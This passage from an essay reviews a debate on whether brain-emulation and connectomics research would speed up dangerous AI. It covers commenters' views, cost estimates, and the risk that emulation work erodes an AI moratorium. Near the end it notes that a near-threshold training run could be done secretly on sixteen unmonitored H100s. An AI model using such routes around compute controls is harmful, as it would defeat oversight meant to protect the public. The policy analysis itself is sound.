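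The author thinks researchers are very unlikely to skip the middle range by going from nothing to a complete emulation in one step, because some parts of the brain are much easier to study than others. Scientists will understand common cells before rare ones, and changes over milliseconds before changes over days. They will also be tempted to fill the gaps by training a network until the whole system works. Training a system to be useful is much easier than training it to be human, so each gap filled this way adds capability without making the result much more human.

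A project could instead leave out the brain's ability to learn, which is probably the most dangerous part to understand. But the author thinks the resulting emulation would be only about as useful as a language model, and a critic said the same of Dalrymple's emulations without memory. Secrecy might work in principle, but a project of this size would run for many years, its staff would move to other jobs, and just knowing that something had worked would help rivals repeat it.

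The author admits to forming these opinions recently, having no expertise in neuroscience, and not looking very hard for a plan that avoids the problem.

### Mice, chimps and month-long people

One commenter thought that the research would stay safe if it worked up through animals, starting with flies and then moving to mice and small primates. An emulated mouse would not turn into a superintelligence however long it ran, and ordinary people could check each emulation against the living animal, which they can't do with a proposed solution to alignment.

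The author agreed about the mouse but worried that somebody could copy the emulation, enlarge its cortex many times over and train it like any other network. The commenter replied that leaks wouldn't matter if governments banned AI research, and that without a ban, AI companies would build superintelligence anyway, since they have no trouble making progress without help.

The author answers that anyone who wants emulated people to save the world must think they would have some important ability that AI lacks. The project's scientists will therefore put that ability into a computer for the first time at some point before the project finishes, and AI developers can build on that work. This argument works against anyone whose hopes depend on emulations being cleverer than AI, but less well against someone who only wants researchers with trustworthy motives, because AI developers have little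 use for the character that makes those emulations valuable.

Another commenter expected the first useful results to be networks that imitate a particular person for a limited time. Thousands of these short-lived copies could then divide a problem among themselves, an idea Dalrymple had also considered. The commenter gave at least a 20 per cent chance that copies lasting six months could save the world within five years. The author was very sceptical that two minutes or half an hour would be long enough, found five to ten hours just about plausible, and thought a month would probably suffice.

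The author also suggests asking mathematicians who spent six months on a problem what would have happened if they had handed it over after three, with the best notes they could write. If colleagues could have finished it from the notes in another four and a half months, short-lived workers might be enough. The survey would be cheap, and the answer affects how much of a brain researchers need to emulate. But the author thinks a six-month copy would be about as hard to make as a permanent one, so settling for the six-month copy would not let the research stop early.

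### Mapping the brain without emulating it

The longest reply mostly agrees with the post. If someone said they were going into emulation research and gave no details, the commenter would guess that the work was harmful. But the commenter makes an exception for connectomics, for much the same reason as Byrnes, who argued in 2023 that mapping the brain would help alignment more than it would help AI developers.

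That argument divides the brain into two parts. The cortex does most of the learning, probably with one fairly uniform method, and a working version of that method on a computer would be very dangerous. A separate set of circuits, partly in the hypothalamus, contains the innate drives that make people hungry, lonely or kind; the commenter calls this the "Steering Subsystem". If humans can be nice, an AI with similar enough drives might be nice too, so alignment researchers would like to know how those circuits work.

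A connectome should help much more with understanding the brain's drives than with understanding how it learns. Neuroscientists have already published tens of thousands of papers on the mouse cortex, and because its structure repeats, a small sample reveals most of what a complete map would. A map also records a single moment, so it might reveal what an animal had learned, but not how it learns. The steering circuits, which produce the drives, don't repeat. They consist of a few thousand small groups of neurons, each with its own job, and specialists characterise about ten a year. At that rate, 3,000 groups would take 300 years, but a complete map would show which ones to study first.

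The commenter isn't worried that somebody will run the map without understanding it, because simulating a chip transistor by transistor is so slow that the fastest modern computer can't play the 1972 game *Pong* in real time that way, and a brain is far more complicated. The analogy is a little weak, because djbinder estimates that a detailed brain simulation could run at human speed on 20,000 chips, though nobody has built one.

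The post gives "a little bit" of credence to the case for connectomics but distrusts the form of the argument. People have often offered to trade a small acceleration of AI for a large gain in safety, and according to the post, the results have been bad. It argues that some of these offers are probably good, but that funders couldn't tell which. A commenter called this an overreaction and said that each argument should be judged on its merits.

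They also disagree about how much time is available. The author thinks general AI is more likely than not to be over 20 years away, and wouldn't shorten a 30-year pause to 28 years for an extra 0.1 per cent chance of solving alignment within ten years. The commenter expects AI sooner and doubts that anyone can delay it for long. A basic human connectome might take until 2040 or 2050 even if the work starts now, and the commenter thinks enhanced researchers, if any exist by then, would want one too.

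I find the argument for mapping fairly convincing, but it is an argument for understanding human motives and copying them into de novo AI, so it gives little support to anyone who wants emulated people instead. Besides the map, an emulation project needs the rules for how neurons change, and both sides consider those rules the dangerous part.

### Does AI still need ideas from the brain?

The danger that emulation research will speed up AI may seem out of date, because AI companies have advanced so quickly without neuroscience. djbinder's memo lists the main inventions behind modern AI and finds a strong influence from neuroscience only in the earliest, such as the idea of a neural network. It finds no influence on transformers, scaling laws or training on human feedback. Its central estimate is that neuroscience contributes about 3 per cent of AI progress. An extra $100 million for emulation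 would add about 7 per cent to a year's spending on the relevant kinds of neuroscience. Multiplying the two gives 0.2 per cent of a year's AI progress, so the investment would bring advanced AI closer by about a day.

The same $100 million brings emulation nine days closer in djbinder's scenario. The ratio between the two numbers depends on guesswork, but both are tiny, which suggests that small grants for emulation do little harm as well as little good.

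An average over past neuroscience is a poor guide to a project large enough to have a real chance of success, because nobody has done such research before. djbinder attributes the weak historical link to brain science not having advanced far enough to produce anything worth using in AI. To allow for this, djbinder supposes a 20 per cent chance per decade that AI stalls and a discovery about the brain restarts progress five years sooner than otherwise. The expected acceleration is then one year per decade, or 10 per cent, which is more than three times the central estimate.

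Some people are betting on such a discovery. A neuroscientist at Flourish wants to collect brain data at several scales "to support the discovery of the core algorithm", and the post mentions a second group, Astera Neuro, with a similar plan and budget. In the interview *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?*, Sussillo (2026) discusses how neuroscience and AI have grown apart and where they might meet again. The Transmitter, which published the interview, suggests that neuroscience may still have insights to offer AI in the long term. Even Schons, who supports emulation, sees emulations as a scientific tool for studying the computational solutions that evolution has found, "so that we might deploy them elsewhere".

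### The objection under a halt

A moratorium changes both sides of the inequality. It raises q because scientists have more time to finish, and it might lower H because nobody would be allowed to use the findings. The commenter who wanted to start with flies thought it would lower H, and would fund emulation as soon as governments had banned AI research.

But H may well go up. While companies are racing ahead with language models, a hint from neuroscience adds little to the danger, because they will probably reach dangerous AI without it. Once governments have shut down the large training runs, a new method that needs little computing power becomes one of the few routes left. The post warns that emulation research would then amount to covert research on AI algorithms and would gradually undermine the pause. So the objection is strongest during a pause, which is also when emulation has a chance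 of arriving in time.

Limits on computing power might not help much. The memo cites Joe Carlsmith's central estimate that a computer could match the brain's cognitive work with about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At that rate, a brain performs about 9.5 × 10²³ operations in its first thirty years, so an AI that learned as efficiently as a person could gain the equivalent of a thirty-year-old's experience while staying just below the limit of 10²⁴ in MIRI's draft agreement. The training run would still need approval from inspectors, but somebody could do it secretly in about two years with the sixteen H100s that the draft leaves unmonitored, which fit in two ordinary servers. Carlsmith's figure is very uncertain, and nobody knows whether the brain's way of learning would run that efficiently on a chip.

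Governments would then have to restrict the ideas themselves, and the two sides of the connectomics debate disagree about whether they could. According to the post, a treaty, professional norms and social stigma could make researchers afraid to share work on new kinds of AI, perhaps delaying it by many years. The commenter points out that basic research on cheaper ways to enrich uranium is still legal everywhere, and expects governments to be worse at policing people who experiment with small models and publish the results. Many of these researchers sincerely believe their work makes AI safer. When campaigners ask for a halt to language models, these researchers can say they dislike them too, and ask for funding.
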